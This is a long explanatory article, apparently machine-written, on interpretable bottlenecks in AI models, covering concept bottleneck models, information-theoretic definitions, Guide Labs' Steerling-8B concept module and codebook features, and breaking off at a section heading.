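# Built and emergent interpretable bottlenecks in AI models

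## What an interpretable bottleneck is and what an overseer wants from it

An interpretable bottleneck is a small set of variables inside an AI model that a person can read and that the model's computation passes through from input to output. An overseer could inspect or change those variables without following all the arithmetic before and after them. Some researchers build such bottlenecks into a model's architecture. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named properties, such as "has wings", and then computes its answer from those predictions. Others look in ordinary models for readable channels that formed during training without anyone designing them.

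The interest in both comes from how people make these models. Developers design a training process, and the model learns its abilities from data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases the developers do not understand the mechanisms that result. A model can therefore do well at a task in a way that nobody intended. Image models have recognised fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, and a small transformer trained on modular addition learned to do it with Fourier transforms. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. By that standard, a readable variable is of little use to an overseer unless reading it improves their predictions or editing it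 gives them some control.

### How a transformer turns text into probabilities

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in, while the stream itself does no processing.

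A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the update is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, aₗ is what attention adds and fₗ is what the feed-forward network adds. After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The model samples a token from them, appends it to the text and goes round again, so that the probability of a whole passage is the product of its next-token probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*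 (2024) sets out.

Anyone who holds the model's weights can print every number in this process. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers, and in large models the residual stream can hold tens of thousands of numbers per token. Interpreting these numbers is probably a bigger problem than their volume. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior, so a high value in the 412th coordinate need not mean anything by itself. In a 2025 review of the field, Sharkey and colleagues reported that individual neurons inside the layers are also hard to interpret because they tend to be "polysemantic", responding to several kinds of feature, and that attention heads are no better.

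### A bottleneck in terms of information

Information theory makes the word "bottleneck" exact. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome, measured in bits. Each time someone rules out half of the probability, they gain one bit. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, use the example of drawing an object from an urn. If the object is equally likely to be blue, green, yellow or gray, its colour has an entropy of 2 bits, because two halvings take four possibilities down to one. Now suppose that an observer sees only a black-and-white photograph, and that the object's shape always rules out two of the four colours. The observer has gained 1 bit and is still 1 bit short. Mutual information is the name for that gain:

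I(colour; shape) = H(colour) − H(colour | shape) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit

H(colour | shape) is the uncertainty about colour that remains once the shape is known. When two things are independent, their mutual information is zero.

Let X be a model's input, Z its readable variables and Y its output. A strict bottleneck makes Y independent of X given Z:

p(y | x, z) = p(y | z), or equivalently I(X; Y | Z) = 0

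In other words, an observer who already knows Z could not predict the output any better by also seeing the input. The output therefore cannot carry more information about the input than Z does, since no later processing can restore what Z left out. Suppose, for example, that a model must name the colour of the object from the urn and Z is a single yes-or-no variable. Z can hold 1 bit and the answer needs 2, so a model working from Z alone can be right at most half the time. If it does better, either information is reaching the output by another path or Z holds more than 1 bit.

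A readable component is a partial channel if information can also reach the output by other paths. Many built systems work this way. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) writes their final step as f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ĉ is the set of predicted concepts and ψ(x) is an unconstrained representation of the input. Because ψ(x) is a side channel, knowing all the predicted concepts is not enough to determine the output.

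A bottleneck is easy to make strict if it doesn't have to be interpretable. The residual stream at any layer, taken over all token positions, is already a strict bottleneck, because the later layers of a standard transformer receive no other input. Elhage and colleagues call such vectors "bottleneck activations" and expect them to be unusually hard to interpret. By their count, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, there are about 100 times as many neurons before that point as the stream has dimensions, and equally many after it. The signals between these neurons have to overlap because the stream has too few dimensions to keep them separate.

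### Completeness, legibility and causal use

An overseer wants Z to be complete, meaning that everything the output Y depends on passes through it. They want it to be legible, so that a person can tell what each variable means. They also want the model to use Z causally, so that editing Z changes Y in the way a person would expect from Z's meaning. "Interpretable" can refer to any of these three properties, and even a very small machine can have some of them without the others.

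A simple mail filter would meet all three demands. Suppose it quarantines any message that has an attachment and comes from an unknown sender. It has a panel with two lamps, labelled "attachment" and "unknown sender", and the quarantine circuit takes its input only from the lamps. An overseer who sees both lamps lit knows that the message will be quarantined. If they switch one off by hand, the message goes through.

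Suppose we add a wire that takes the sender's address straight to the circuit, so that the filter also quarantines everything from one domain. The labels are still accurate, and switching off a lamp still releases an ordinary suspicious message. But the filter is no longer complete, because it now quarantines some mail while both lamps are dark, and the panel doesn't show why.

Suppose we remove that wire again, take the labels off the lamps and change their code. The left lamp now lights when exactly one of the two facts holds, the right lamp lights when the sender is unknown, and the circuit quarantines a message when the right lamp is lit and the left one is dark. Everything passes through the panel, and each edit has exactly the effect that the code implies. But the panel is not legible, because an overseer without the code cannot tell what a lit lamp means. They would work out a two-lamp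 code in an afternoon, but the residual stream presents the same problem with thousands of dimensions.

Causal use can also fail in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the panel has its original lamps and labels again, but a dimmer makes the "attachment" lamp slightly brighter when the sender is unknown. The circuit uses that brightness instead of the "unknown sender" lamp. Both lamps are still correct about every message when read as on or off, and no information bypasses the panel. But when the overseer switches off "unknown sender", expecting the message to go through, the message stays in quarantine.

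Something close to the dimmer happens in real concept bottleneck models. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, separate a variable that encodes all of its concept from a variable that encodes only its concept. The usual training objective requires that each concept be recoverable from its own variable, which secures "all" and does nothing for "only". In the worst case, they note, a single concept variable could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. Their stricter condition is

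I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0

where Cⱼ is the true value of concept j and Zⱼ is the variable that stands for it. Once Cⱼ is known, the input should give no further information about Zⱼ. The formula resembles the one for a strict bottleneck but guards against a different failure. I(X; Y | Z) = 0 excludes information that travels around the readable variables, while I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0 excludes information that travels inside them under somebody else's label. Without the stricter condition an edit to Zⱼ may also alter whatever else the variable was carrying, and the overseer cannot tell which part of the change moved the output. Researchers call this extra content leakage, and have several ways of measuring it.

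The strict-bottleneck formula, I(X; Y | Z) = 0, can hold even when Z is not a bottleneck. Suppose the lamps copy the two facts correctly, but the circuit reads those facts directly from the message. The lamps then predict the outcome perfectly, so the formula holds, but flipping a lamp does nothing because the circuit doesn't use the lamps. This is why the definition of a bottleneck requires that the computation pass through Z, and not just that Z predict the output. If nobody can check the wiring, someone has to edit Z to test whether the output depends on it.

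Edits on real models tend to give intermediate results. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an internal vector into a paragraph of English and another to turn the paragraph back into a vector. The paragraphs are easy to read, but some make false claims about the input, such as that a text about a dynasty mentions a particular king when it does not, though the general theme is usually right. The team then tested an edit when Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with the word "rabbit". They rewrote the paragraph to be about a mouse, converted the difference into a vector and added it to the residual stream. This worked roughly half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. The text therefore had some causal connection to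 the rhyme, but editing it was not a reliable way to control the rhyme.

How much an overseer should care about each demand depends on the job. A partial channel may serve quite well for catching a model that is planning a fraud, provided that such plans tend to show up in it, even if half the computation happens elsewhere. It is much harder to conclude from a clean reading that there is no plan, because that requires completeness, or at least good evidence about what the other paths carry. An overseer who hopes to correct the model by hand needs causal use above all, since editing even a perfectly accurate display has no effect if the model doesn't use what is displayed.

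### Building a bottleneck or finding one

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability. Intrinsic methods build transparency into the architecture and training process, while post-hoc methods apply outside tools to a finished model. The paper distinguishes them by what it calls causal necessity, which means that the readable components of an intrinsic method lie on the computation path, so modifying them directly changes the output. A typical post-hoc tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in a model's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so an overseer who relies on the probe may be monitoring information that doesn't affect the output.

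Whether someone built a channel doesn't determine whether it is strict. Gao and colleagues classify models with side channels as intrinsic designs that give up some structural fidelity for capability, so a designer can build a partial channel. A component that researchers identify only after training may still lie on the computation path, and editing the component can confirm this.

A builder fixes the form of Z in advance, choosing the concepts, the values each can take and the parts of the model that may read them. If the design has no side channel, completeness follows from the architecture, and the variables are already named. The builder must still make the model use the variables as labelled, and training often works against this. As Almudévar and colleagues note, in most real problems the listed concepts do not fully determine the right answer, so p(y | c) differs from p(y | c, x).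 Two birds of different species, for example, may match on every listed attribute. A model that uses only those attributes must then get some birds wrong. Because training rewards accuracy, it also rewards any graded value or side channel that brings in the missing information. Gao and colleagues call the loss of capacity from forcing representations into human terms an "alignment tax".

A finder takes Z as training leaves it. Because this puts no constraint on the model, it does not reduce the model's accuracy, and it works on models that people already use. It might also reveal variables that no designer would have thought to list. But nothing guarantees that Z covers everything that drives the model's behaviour, so the finder has to measure how much of the behaviour Z accounts for, and then edit Z to see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global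 Workspace in Language Models* describes a partial channel called the J-space, a set of internal directions tied to words the model is disposed to say, and reports that most of the model's features lie outside it. The reasoning that language models write out before they answer is neither entirely built nor entirely found, since developers ask for the text but do not fully control how much of the computation goes through it.

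## The case for building: concept layers from image classifiers to language models

People who build bottlenecks hold that an explanation of a model deserves trust only if the model computes its answer through the things the explanation mentions, and that the surest way to achieve this is to train the model to do so. Rudin (2018) made this argument about the scoring systems that courts, hospitals and lenders use, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. In 2026 the company Guide Labs made the same argument about language models and trained one, Steerling-8B, to show that the idea works at a useful size.

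### Why an explanation fitted afterwards can mislead

Rudin criticizes the common practice of training a model too complicated for anyone to follow, then fitting a simpler model that reproduces most of its outputs and calling the simpler model an explanation. Such an explanation cannot be fully faithful, because if it reproduced the original computation exactly, it would be the original model, and nobody would need the complicated one. It must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which. If it agrees with the original model 90% of the time, for example, a judge cannot tell whether a particular defendant's case is among the 10% it gets wrong.

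A model can also match another model's outputs while using different features. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. ProPublica's model was therefore poor evidence of which features COMPAS uses, whether or not COMPAS is fair.

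Rudin's alternative can be very simple. A rule list that a learning algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida, predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. It makes about as many errors as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. With that many inputs, a 1% typing error rate would put at least one mistake in more than half of the forms. Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate, and cites a project on electrical grid failures in New York. The choice of algorithm there changed performance by at most 1%, but reading the models exposed faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved performance much more.

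These arguments are most convincing for the kind of data Rudin mostly discusses, tables whose columns already mean something. Nobody can write a three-rule list over the pixels of a photograph. The argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to post-hoc work that uses a second model to imitate the first. It does not apply to a researcher who reads a variable inside the original model, although they may still misread it.

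In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs (2026) trace the problems with post-hoc interpretability tools to training, which rewards a language model only for predicting text. The tools all depend on further structure that ordinary training does not encourage. Probing relies on the assumption that a model uses the concepts present in its activations. To measure how much an input word matters, researchers often replace it with zeros or a random token, but the model never learned to treat these as a missing word, so its output may change because the input is unfamiliar. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a finished model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, find different features when trained from different random starts. The Guide Labs team also cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which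 random baselines did as well as trained autoencoders on tests of probing and causal editing.

Their last objection would hold even if the tools worked perfectly. Two training runs can produce equally accurate models with different internal mechanisms, and the explanations of the two can contradict each other. A faithful explanation therefore describes only the model that a particular run happened to produce. Madsen and colleagues answer this by fixing the list of concepts before training, so that the models from every run use the same concepts. That makes runs easier to compare, but the parameters still differ from run to run. An overseer who has to watch one particular model also presumably wants to know how that model works, even if its mechanisms are an accident of training.

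The team concede that each post-hoc method can in principle succeed. What they say is missing is a guarantee, and they define "inherent interpretability" by the conditions that would supply one. Three of the five restate causal use, legibility and completeness, although the variables need only account for a stated share of the prediction, as long as the developers report the remainder. The explanation must also predict the effect of an edit before anyone runs the edited model, to within a tolerance ξ:

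|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

where Δℓ is the actual change in an output score and Δ̂ℓ the change that the explanation implies. Finally, training must have prepared the model for edits of that kind, and Steerling-8B itself later gave a good illustration of why this matters.

### The original concept bottleneck model

Unlike the columns of a table, individual pixels have no clear meaning, but a network can learn to compute meaningful features from them. Older systems for recognising faces and animals worked this way before end-to-end neural networks became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea with modern networks and tested it on knee X-rays and photographs of birds.

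The X-ray task is to grade osteoarthritis on a four-level scale that radiologists use. The data hold 36,369 examples, and for each one radiologists have also recorded ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the space in the joint. These ten features are the concepts c. The model runs in two steps:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here g is a large image network that takes the X-ray x and returns ten numbers, and f is a small network that takes those ten numbers and returns a grade. Since f has no access to the X-ray, the ten numbers form a strict bottleneck. To build one, the designer only has to resize one layer of an ordinary network to have one neuron per concept, and add a training penalty that pulls each neuron's output towards its concept's recorded value.

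The concept loss measures how far ĉ is from the radiologists' features, and the task loss measures how far ŷ is from the true grade. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these two losses.

In independent training, g learns to predict the features from the X-ray, while f separately learns to predict the grade from the features the radiologists recorded. f receives g's predictions only when someone uses the model, so it has not been trained on inputs that contain g's errors.

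Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on g's predictions, so f can adapt to the mistakes that g tends to make.

Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising

task loss + λ × concept loss

λ sets how much weight the concepts get in training. As λ shrinks to zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network, and as it grows very large, the result approaches sequential training. Joint training lets errors in the grade change the concept neurons, which helps the model predict the grade but can make a neuron match its named concept less closely.

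A radiologist can then correct the model. If the neuron for bone spurs is high because of an artefact in the image, they can set it to the right value and rerun f to update the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted features with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten features cut the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Independently trained models did best when all ten features were corrected and slightly worse than the others when none were, as expected, since their second stage had learned only from true features.

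The error of one X-ray model rose slightly when the researchers replaced its predicted features with the true ones. It was a joint model with λ at 0.01, so the grade counted far more than the features in training. Its neurons still had their clinical names, and every prediction still passed through them, but f had come to depend on something other than the features they were named for. Koh and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the task and on the concepts does not determine how well a model will respond to correction. They also found that corrections were less effective when f was a single linear layer instead of a small network, and they could not explain why.

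Correcting the bird model takes more steps. It sorts photographs into 200 species using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. In the sequential and joint versions, f reads raw scores rather than yes-or-no values, so there is no true value to copy in. The researchers instead set a score to the 5th percentile of its range in the training data for "no", or to the 95th for "yes". They changed related attributes together, so marking a wing as black also marked it as not red. Accuracy improved substantially, though usually only after several groups of corrections. These results somewhat overstate how well correction would work in practice, because the simulated expert never made a mistake and the true attributes came from a majority vote within each species, so every correction supplied the value typical of the correct species.

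Such an edit changes the values the model uses to make its prediction, but does not show what would happen if the world were different. Koh and colleagues imagine that swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. A model could use swelling to predict the arthritis grade, and correcting its estimate of the swelling would improve the prediction, but reducing the patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

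Their experiments also compared building concepts into a network with searching for them afterward. The researchers trained ordinary networks without concepts, then fitted linear probes to recover the same properties. The probes got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, against 3% for the concept neurons, and also did worse on the X-rays. If a designer knows in advance which concepts matter, it seems better to train for them than to hope the network learns them on its own. However, these were fairly small image networks, and a large language model learns far more that its designers didn't specify. Concepts can also make a model rely less on misleading cues. When the researchers trained on images with each species pasted onto its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds and the bottleneck models about 48 to 50%. They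 call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to have the same effect.

### What later designs tried to repair

In the original design, someone must label every training example with every concept, and those concepts must be sufficient for the task. Much of the later work relaxes one of these requirements. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, over 80% of them about images alone. They distinguish choosing concepts and their meanings from connecting those concepts to patterns in the data, and a design can fail at either.

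The later stage of a model can exploit extra information in graded concept scores. Hard concepts address this by rounding each score to yes or no before the later stage receives it. Ten such concepts can carry at most ten bits, and a person who reads "yes" has seen everything the later stage receives. Rounding also discards uncertainty, so a barely visible bone spur and an obvious one are recorded the same way. A concept can still be marked "yes" for the wrong reasons. Knab and colleagues found that most designs still use continuous scores, and that some recent ones use hard concepts alongside them.

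Real data rarely come with complete and accurate concept labels, so a model that represents each concept with a single number has to give up accuracy. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2022) replace that number with a vector, which can hold more detail about the concept. In their experiments, correcting concepts by hand raised accuracy more than it did in standard bottleneck models. But they also write that the vectors capture meaning "including and beyond their ground truth labels". This extra information helps determine the model's answer, and an overseer cannot tell from the label what it is.

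Label-free designs remove the human annotator. A language model proposes a list of concepts that distinguish the classes, such as "hooked beak" or "webbed feet" for birds. A vision-language model, trained on captioned pictures to place images and phrases in a common space, then scores each photograph by its similarity to each phrase. A designer can therefore have hundreds of concepts for a new task within hours. But a concept's name is accurate only if its scores measure that concept. The score for "hooked beak" might instead track how much a picture resembles pictures of eagles, which would be hard to detect without some human labels for comparison.

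An unsupervised channel carries information that the concept list leaves out. Such gaps are nearly unavoidable when a model has to generate something, because no practical list of properties specifies every detail of a picture. In the concept bottleneck generative models that Ismail and colleagues introduced in 2024, the later stage receives the named concepts c and a set of unnamed variables u, and an extra loss pushes the two to point in different directions so that u does not duplicate c. The pair (c, u) is still a strict bottleneck, but c, the readable part, is only a partial channel. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that if anything other than the concepts can reach the output, a person who switches off one concept cannot be sure that the other path isn't carrying it as well.

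Researchers added concept layers to language models later than to image classifiers. Sun and colleagues put one into large language models in 2025, using concepts that ChatGPT wrote for particular datasets. The concepts for a collection of news articles covered world affairs, sport, business and technology. Madsen and colleagues consider such lists good but far too narrow to supervise a general model. Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, give every word several "sense vectors" instead of using named concepts. Both efforts were much smaller than Steerling-8B.

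### Atlas, a concept vocabulary for over a trillion tokens

Building a concept layer into a general language model requires a list of concepts covering nearly everything people write about, and a very large amount of text labeled with those concepts. Guide Labs produced both with an automated pipeline called Atlas.

The team sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code, and split them into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. A language model from Mistral gave each chunk about 10 to 15 free-form tags describing its subject, purpose and tone. For instance, a passage from a guide to the video game *Pokémon* got tags such as "gaming", "how-to" and "random-generation". This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct. Many were near-duplicates. The team wanted this, because they could merge synonyms later but could not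 recover an idea that no tag had recorded.

The next step turned the tags into concepts. Software placed each tag in a space where similar meanings lie close together and grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up in the same one. A language model checked each cluster for coherence, eliminating about 17,000, and wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each of the others. Several rounds of merging left 33,732 labels. About 130 of these cover tone, references to demographic groups, and eight categories that the team calls alignment-relevant, and the rest describe content.

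A smaller model then learned to assign these labels and labeled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks and well over a trillion tokens. Its labels are noisy. A language-model judge rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average for text the smaller model had not trained on. The team counted a rating of 2 or higher as a success, because at that level the concept is at least minimally present. The labels are also incomplete, since nobody recorded which concepts were absent from each chunk.

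A language model might give a fluent name to a cluster that has no meaning a person would recognise. To check, the team showed nine people lists of words that occur unusually often alongside a concept, for 100 concepts, and asked them to name what the words had in common. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent. In a follow-up with 34 concepts, people who did not know where the names came from rated how well different names fitted the words. Atlas names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people scored 3.50, and names borrowed from neighbouring concepts scored between 2 and 3. This is decent evidence that the names are generally sensible, although 34 concepts is about a tenth of a percent of the library.

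For an overseer, the vocabulary's coverage may matter more than the quality of the names. Nearly every entry is a topic, like state elections or gradient descent. An overseer can learn from a topic what a passage is about, but much less about the model's goal in using it.

### The concept module in Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters and, unlike most language models, generates text by diffusion. During training, it learns to fill in a random share of tokens hidden behind a mask symbol. When it writes, it fills in 64 tokens at a time, in any order, and can use all the earlier text. The team preferred diffusion partly because the model is already used to masks standing in for missing words, so masking a word is a fairer way to test what happens without it. The concept module doesn't depend on diffusion, and the team also trained smaller next-token models with the same module.

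The module sits between the last layer of the transformer and the output, or unembedding, matrix. An ordinary model would pass the transformer's final vector h at each token position directly to that matrix. Steerling-8B first divides h into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The known part k̂ comes from the Atlas labels. A small network takes h as input and gives each known concept i an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned vector Kᵢ, and k̂ is the sum of these vectors weighted by their activations, k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ. The unknown part û works the same way, but its concepts are unlabeled and the model learns them during training. There are around 100,000 unknown concepts, three times as many as known ones. In the finished model, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones contribute at any position, so a person has at most 160 to look through. The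 residual ε is what is left over, h − k̂ − û.

The three parts add up to h exactly, because ε is defined as whatever the other two lack. So in a sense the module doesn't narrow anything when the finished model runs, since the output matrix receives the same vector with or without it. One could attach such a module to any language model, give the concepts random vectors, and still get a perfect sum, with the residual making up most of h. The division is meaningful only if training has moved most of the content of h into the concept parts. The team tried a version without the residual, which would have forced everything through the concepts, but it lost enough capability that they kept the residual.

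Several pressures in training push towards a meaningful division. The ordinary language-modelling loss rewards correct words. A concept loss rewards activations that match the Atlas labels. The labels say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the model combines its activations across the chunk's hidden tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

k_chunk = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

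If three tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93, so one token with a high activation is enough to make the result high.

A reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what remains of h after the correctly labelled concepts are subtracted, which leaves less for the residual. An independence loss penalises correlation between û and k̂ so that the unknown concepts do not repeat the known ones. It detects only linear dependence, which Madsen and colleagues argue is the right kind to penalise because everything after the module is linear. During pretraining this loss adjusts only the unknown concepts, so if a known concept carries information beyond what its name describes, the loss does not remove it.

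Early in training, the model also replaces its predicted known part with one built from the true labels, which stops the language-modelling loss from encoding extra information in the activations. This is close to Koh and colleagues' independent training, except that the model makes the replacement every time at first, half the time by the end of pretraining, and never by the end of the following stage. A second measure randomly drops pieces of the residual, at a rate that later rises from 10% to 30%, so that the model cannot depend on it too heavily. The residual still accounts for a minority share of the predictions.

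### One score taken apart, and a concept suppressed

The score, or logit, for a word y is the product of h̄ and that word's row W_y in the output matrix. Multiplying a sum by a fixed vector is the same as multiplying each part and adding the results, so

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

and the first term splits further into one contribution kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) for each known concept. No estimation is involved. This is what the builders mean by an exact explanation, and it holds because nothing non-linear stands between the module and the logits.

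In the sentence "She took her case to the …", the two leading candidates for the next word are "court" and "press". All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Part of the vector | Activation | Contribution to "court" | Contribution to "press" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: legal proceedings | 0.9 | 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.70 | 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45 |
| Known: journalism | 0.3 | 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15 | 0.3 × 4.0 = 1.20 |
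| Unknown concept | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.60 |
| Residual | n/a | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Logit | | 3.40 | 2.00 |

"Court" leads by 1.4, which would give it a probability of about 80% if these were the only two words in the vocabulary. Nearly all of its support comes from the concept of legal proceedings. The contributions add up in logits, not probabilities, so a concept that raises every candidate equally has no effect on the choice, even if its contributions are large. Explaining the choice therefore requires comparing columns.

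We can suppress "legal proceedings" by setting its activation to zero. The residual has to stay at its old value, because recomputing it as h − k̂ − û would add back exactly what the edit removed and leave the logits unchanged. The logit for "court" falls to 0.70, as expected from the table. But the logit for "press" rises to 2.45, because the suppressed concept had been lowering it, and "press" now has a probability of about 85%.

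In this example the rise is harmless, since "press" is a sensible word. Across a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it isn't. When the Guide Labs team subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing" in this way, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" went up, simply because their vectors happened to point away from it. Steerling-8B therefore uses a one-sided rule:

new ℓ_v = ℓ_v − s × max(0, W_v·e)

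where e is the concept's direction scaled to length one and s is the strength of the suppression. Tokens that the concept favours lose score, and the others stay where they were. With s set to cancel the concept's contribution to "court" exactly, "court" drops to 0.70 as before, "press" stays at 2.00, and its probability is about 79%. The one-sided rule works better than plain subtraction, but it is no longer the same as removing the concept from the sum, so the table alone does not predict its effect on every word.

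### Everything below the module

To suppress a concept, Steerling-8B's software also subtracts the concept's direction from the transformer's hidden vectors across a range of layers before the module. To encourage a concept, it adds the direction instead. The guarantee of an exact sum no longer applies to these changes, because the altered vectors pass through more attention and feed-forward layers before they reach the module.

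The team discovered how much this matters late in pretraining, when they tried to steer a nearly finished model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated both the presence of the concept and the quality of the writing from 0 to 2. Steering scored higher than prompting on the presence of the concept (1.07 against 0.91) but lower on quality (0.97 against 1.59). Among less frequent concepts, roughly a third never became active in the module, however strongly the team steered. The model used all these directions to compute its outputs but had not learned to respond when the team added one from outside. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the missing condition in their own list, since training had never included such an edit.

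They then trained the model to respond to edits. In four short phases, the software injected a concept's direction at tokens where the concept belonged, and extra losses rewarded the model for activating that concept and for favouring words associated with it. Both scores improved, to 1.25 and 1.06. The combined score reached 1.15, about the same as prompting had achieved on the earlier checkpoint. So the builders can make their variables respond to edits, but in this case the architecture was not enough without further training.

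A harder limit is that the exact sum starts from h and does not show how the transformer computed h. The module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and nearly all the rest belong to the underlying transformer, which is as opaque as any other. If "tax law" has an activation of 0.9, a reader learns that it is pushing the next word in a certain direction, but not whether the model worked out the legal point, remembered it from a similar text, or picked up on what the user seemed to want to hear. If those three processes ended in the same h, they would produce identical tables. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that inherent interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency".

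The module also reads the vector at one token position just before that vector becomes a word, so information that attention moves between positions in earlier layers doesn't pass through it. If a model computed early in a paragraph how the paragraph should end, the transformer's hidden states could carry that information forward, and it would appear among the concepts only where it began to affect the words.

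## Discrete codes and text channels, built in or added to a finished model

The concepts in a concept layer are named from the start, but someone has to list them, and anything the list leaves out must reach the output some other way or be lost. Designers can instead restrict the form of the channel and let training determine what it carries. They might allow only a few entries from a table of codes, a few slots of shared memory, or ordinary English. With codes and slots, people have to work out the meanings afterwards. Some of these channels carry the model's own computation, while others are added to a finished model. An added channel is between built and emergent, because a designer builds the channel but the model was trained without it.

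### Replacing an activation with codes

Vector quantisation replaces a vector with the closest match from a fixed list. The list is the codebook and its entries are the codes. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, put codebooks inside transformers, so that each codebook passes on only a few of its thousands of codes at a time. They measure closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

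sim(a, cᵢ) = (a · cᵢ) / (|a| |cᵢ|)

where a is the activation and cᵢ is the i-th code. The sum of the k most similar codes then replaces a. Suppose the codebook holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the activation is (3, 1). The similarities are about 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89. With k = 1 the rest of the network receives (1, 0), and with k = 2 it receives (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). The activation (5, 1) gives the same results, so nothing after the codebook can tell the two apart.

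Choosing the nearest code makes training difficult because a tiny change in the activation usually doesn't change the choice. The gradient, which training uses to adjust the network, is therefore zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if the activation had passed through unchanged. Among the codes, only the chosen ones also receive gradients. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the codes tend to grow until training becomes unstable. To prevent this, an extra loss keeps the chosen codes close to the activations they replace.

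Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to pretrained models and fine-tuned the whole network. When they froze the language model and trained only the codes, it predicted 31% of next tokens correctly on Wikipedia text, compared with 46% when they fine-tuned everything. Because fine-tuning changes the model, what someone learns from the codes may not hold for the original.

One code from a codebook of 10,000 can carry at most log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. With k codes in no particular order, the limit is the logarithm of the number of possible selections:

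capacity = log₂ (10,000 choose k)

This comes to 91 bits for 8 codes and 804 bits for 100. A vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 16,384 bits, so each codebook is a very narrow bottleneck. But the largest model in the study has 384 codebooks, one for each of the 16 attention heads in its 24 layers. With 8 codes per head, 3,072 codes are active at every token, and together they could carry about 35,000 bits. A person could inspect any one codebook fairly easily but could hardly inspect all 384.

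### What the codes turned out to mean

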